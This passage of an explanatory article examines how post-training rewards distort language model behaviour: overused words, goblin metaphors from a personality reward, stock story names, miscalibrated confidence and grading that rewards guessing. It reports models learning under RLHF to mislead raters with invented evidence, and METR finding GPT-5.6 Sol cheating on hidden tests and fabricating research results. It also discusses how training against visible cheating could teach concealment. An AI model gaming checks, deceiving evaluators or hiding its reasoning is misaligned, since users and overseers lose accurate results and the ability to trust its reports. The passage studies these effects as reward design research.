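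The tuned version had gone through supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, so this comparison alone is not enough to attribute the change to human preferences. In the second part, Juzek and Ward generated many versions of the same abstracts and scored each one by how many of the favored words it contained. They paired high- and low-scoring versions of 30 abstracts, matched for length, and removed any version with notorious words such as "delve". The 400 participants came from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South.

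After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 choices left. Participants preferred the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time. When that version contained "nuanced", they preferred it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out.

The evidence for an overall preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward's report of high significance suggests. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made about 20 and each pair received about 135. A second analysis allows for these repeated judgments but tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The paired versions could also have differed in other ways, such as sentence structure.

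If the preference is real, a small β could magnify it as it does the preference for length. At β = 0.02, a 52.4% win rate would multiply the odds of the version with more of the favoured words by about 120.

### The goblins

A case at OpenAI provides a clearer link between a reward and a word. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mostly in playful metaphors. The company later noticed that the word was especially common among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

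The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI also compared answers to the same training problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with these words. The reward was supposed to measure a playful style, but creature metaphors had become an easy way to score well.

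The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied this reward only to training samples with the Nerdy instructions, but creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, as can happen when the same parameters produce both. Model-written answers with creature words also entered the supervised fine-tuning data, which trained the model to imitate them. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's data, including some with raccoons, trolls and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5.

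OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the cause was found, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning these creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

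### Stock names in stories

Other favored words have no such clear origin. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI to write a story, without giving a topic, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. More than half had a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character called Elias. The table compares how often three of these words occur per million words.

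| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | Stories in its post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Hamilton and Mimno looked for a source in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute. Of the 78,958 stories in the data used after pretraining, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. These stories are a plausible source, but Hamilton and Mimno conclude that the stories' frequency alone cannot explain why the words dominate the output. They suggest that training may favor such stories because many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters.

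The average over all the stories may also be the wrong comparison. Much of the collection is fan fiction, where the request often determines the characters. A model given no topic would draw more on generic fiction examples, where the lighthouse stories were concentrated. For DPO, the researchers counted words only in the preferred answers, so the count doesn't show whether the words were more common there than in the rejected answers. If they were equally common in both, DPO would probably do little to make them more likely. Retraining OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories would be a more direct test.

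Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters from the same model had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the usual names in the prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models began to repeat other names, much as GPT-4o often picked 37 when told not to pick 42. The bans also more than halved the share of generated names that appear in civil registries.

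Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success when the model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities. Software chose among the sets, favoring names that had appeared less often in earlier stories, which cut the chance of a repeated name to 0.4%. Most of the improvement remained without the record of earlier names, so the models could already produce much more varied names than they used when writing a story straight through.

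## Correctness as judged and correctness in fact

Readers can easily spot padding or an overused image such as a lighthouse, but a wrong answer may look just like a right one. To reward correctness, developers rely on a rater's judgment, a right-or-wrong grade based on a stored answer, or an automatic check such as a software test. None of these measures everything that matters to the user.

### Raters with a few minutes to decide

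*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argue for its choice. In the other, it had to solve difficult programming problems from the APPS dataset.

The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, a solution earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests. This rule imitated student programmers in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had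 three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort doesn't explain it either.

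After training, the reading model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence for them. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

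### A dispute over missing text

In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the experiment caused much of the effect. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story text. Since neither the language model nor its reward model usually had enough information to identify the right answer, training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive. The software also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

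Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be correct, but not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

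A LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second point is reasonable, since the raters in the railway example can't check the year either. But a developer would normally want the model itself to see the passage it is answering questions about. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

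### Grades that give nothing for "I don't know"

Grading against a stored answer removes the rater's mistakes, but it usually treats "I don't know" as an error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the right answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining has a score of 0. If each error costs one point, the guess is worth

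$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4,$$

so the model does better to abstain. With a penalty of $L$ points, a guess pays only if its chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The same calculation applies when the grade serves as a reward in training. Suppose a model guesses on half of such questions and abstains on the rest, and training doesn't improve its guesses. At β = 0.5, under the reward-tilted formula, the share of guesses rises to 65% with plain grading and falls to 31% with the one-point penalty. Learned rewards can have a similar effect to plain grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

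Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how grading by accuracy alone can also discourage developers from adopting a safeguard. They had four models answer 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows average scores when the prompt did not mention grading.

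| Model | Plain accuracy | With safeguard | One-point penalty | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also withheld some correct answers, so it lowered plain accuracy while improving the penalized score. Scores without the safeguard also rose when the prompt stated the equivalent of a one-point penalty. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.18. The models could evidently withhold some bad guesses when told that errors would be penalized. Under the equivalent of 3-point and 9-point penalties, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

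Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in each question of existing benchmarks. This makes the incentive clear, though users rarely say how much an error would matter to them. The experiment didn't train models under different grading rules, so it doesn't measure how many false answers are due to grading. Other causes include the demonstrations of unknown facts described earlier.

### Whether a stated confidence is accurate

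Instead of abstaining, a model can give an answer with an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. An early result suggested that post-training damages calibration. In plots OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less closely afterward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces these plots.

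Those plots used the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial systems don't make available. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead asked 15 models to state a probability with each answer to 200 multiple-choice questions. They graded the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A confidence of 90% scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

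Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25%.

That baseline is of limited use for judging calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that always stated 70% and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model's expected score cannot exceed 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does indicate poor calibration. Within each generation, larger models scored better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort and 0.117 with the standard setting.

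Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were correct, so the error rate was roughly nine times what the stated confidence implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one version of the test and mildly overconfident in a harder one.

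An overconfident model's estimates can still help identify which of its answers are more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its odds for each. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87. In about 71% of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher stated odds, compared with 50% expected by chance. This figure measures only the ranking, so it would be the same even if every estimate were twice as high as it should be.

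Post-training therefore doesn't always produce badly calibrated confidence. These tests compare finished models, though, so they can't show which stage of training caused the differences.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects such a reward to make a model overconfident, because it targets accuracy alone. Damani and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which uses scoring rules that favor accurate confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

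$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence.

For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns −0.4 on average, the same as under the one-point penalty. Stating 30% earns 0.3 − 0.21, or 0.09. If the chance of being right is $p$, the best stated confidence is $p$ and the expected reward is $p^2$. The model therefore gains both from being right more often and from reporting its confidence accurately. It also has no reason to abstain, because even a weak guess has a positive expected reward if the stated confidence is accurate.

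A logarithmic penalty also favors accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit, so it can reward giving wrong answers on purpose. With that penalty, an answer that has a 30% chance of being correct and is labeled with 30% confidence would earn $0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.7\ln 0.7$, or −0.31, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. With the squared penalty, the wrong answer still earns 0, but the 30% guess earns 0.09.

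*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence expressed during the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer. *Narrow Decision Models* describes another version, for models that choose among fixed options, which subtracts the probability the model gave its choice from the usual reward of 1 or 0. A choice with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1 if it is right and −0.9 if it is wrong. On average, this moves the model toward a lower Brier score.

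All of these methods need a reliable grade for each training answer. If raters grade the answers in the railway example, they mark C correct whenever they believe it, and the reward trains the model to state high confidence in the wrong year.

### What a passed test leaves unchecked

An automatic check applies the same rule every time, but it covers only what somebody wrote into it. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the two tests are that 2024 returns true and 2023 returns false. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 passes both tests, although it is wrong about 1900. A function that returns true only for 2024 also passes both.

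All three functions earn the same reward, so under the reward-tilted formula they keep their original proportions. The table uses invented starting probabilities and shows the limit as β approaches zero.

| Program | Before training | Two tests | With a test for 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Divisible by 4 only | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0 |
| True only for 2024 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
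| Programs that fail both versions | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

With two tests, every program passes after training, but only 39% are correct. The extra test rules out the common mistake, but the program that merely reproduces the expected results still passes. That program becomes more common because fewer other programs pass.

Grading mathematics by the final answer has the same weakness, since it doesn't check the reasoning. In Rao and colleagues' study, human experts rejected 28% to 49% of the automatically accepted solutions, and the share was highest on problems that took the most attempts. Tests for larger software projects may also leave out security, readability or parts of the user's request.

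### Passing without doing the task

A model can also pass a test by exploiting it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits errors in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

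The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. This can underestimate ability, because the model might also have succeeded by legitimate means. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and excluding them left several informative long tasks without data. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Based on other evidence, it believed the model was not significantly more capable than the leading models.

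METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It cautions that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World, which quotes the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks.

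METR's test doesn't show how the model acquired this behavior. But if a training environment has the same kind of weakness, reinforcement learning will strengthen any behavior that exploits it. If one sampled attempt solves a task and another passes the check without solving it, GRPO gives both the same advantage.

Penalizing signs of cheating in the model's written reasoning would introduce another proxy, because the model could avoid the penalty by hiding the signs while still cheating. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning, and warned that fewer visible problems in a future model could mean the model had learned to evade detection.

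### Where the check is sound

In the railway example, suppose a reliable check gives a reward of 1 to A and B, the two correct answers, and 0 to C and D. Expected true value is 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.71 at β = 0.5, and it approaches 0.89 as β gets smaller. With the raters' reward, it was 0.62 at β = 1 but 0.02 at β = 0.1. Training harder on the reliable check keeps raising expected true value, even though the check gives the same reward to B's useful explanation and A's bare answer.

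Experiments in mathematics show a similar pattern. When Mittal and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for correct final answers, both models' accuracy on the separate MATH-500 problems at the end of training was within 0.1 points of their accuracy with early stopping. When they varied β, giving the correctness reward more weight made training more stable and more effective. Like the reward, the test graded only final answers, so it doesn't rule out faulty reasoning, but a model can't do well on hundreds of new problems by memorizing the training answers.

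The disputed reading and programming experiments also provide evidence that better rewards help. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of a proxy for it, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A learned reward can also improve accuracy. Chandna and colleagues used a reward model trained on general human preferences, and accuracy still rose by 23 percentage points once both models could read the story.
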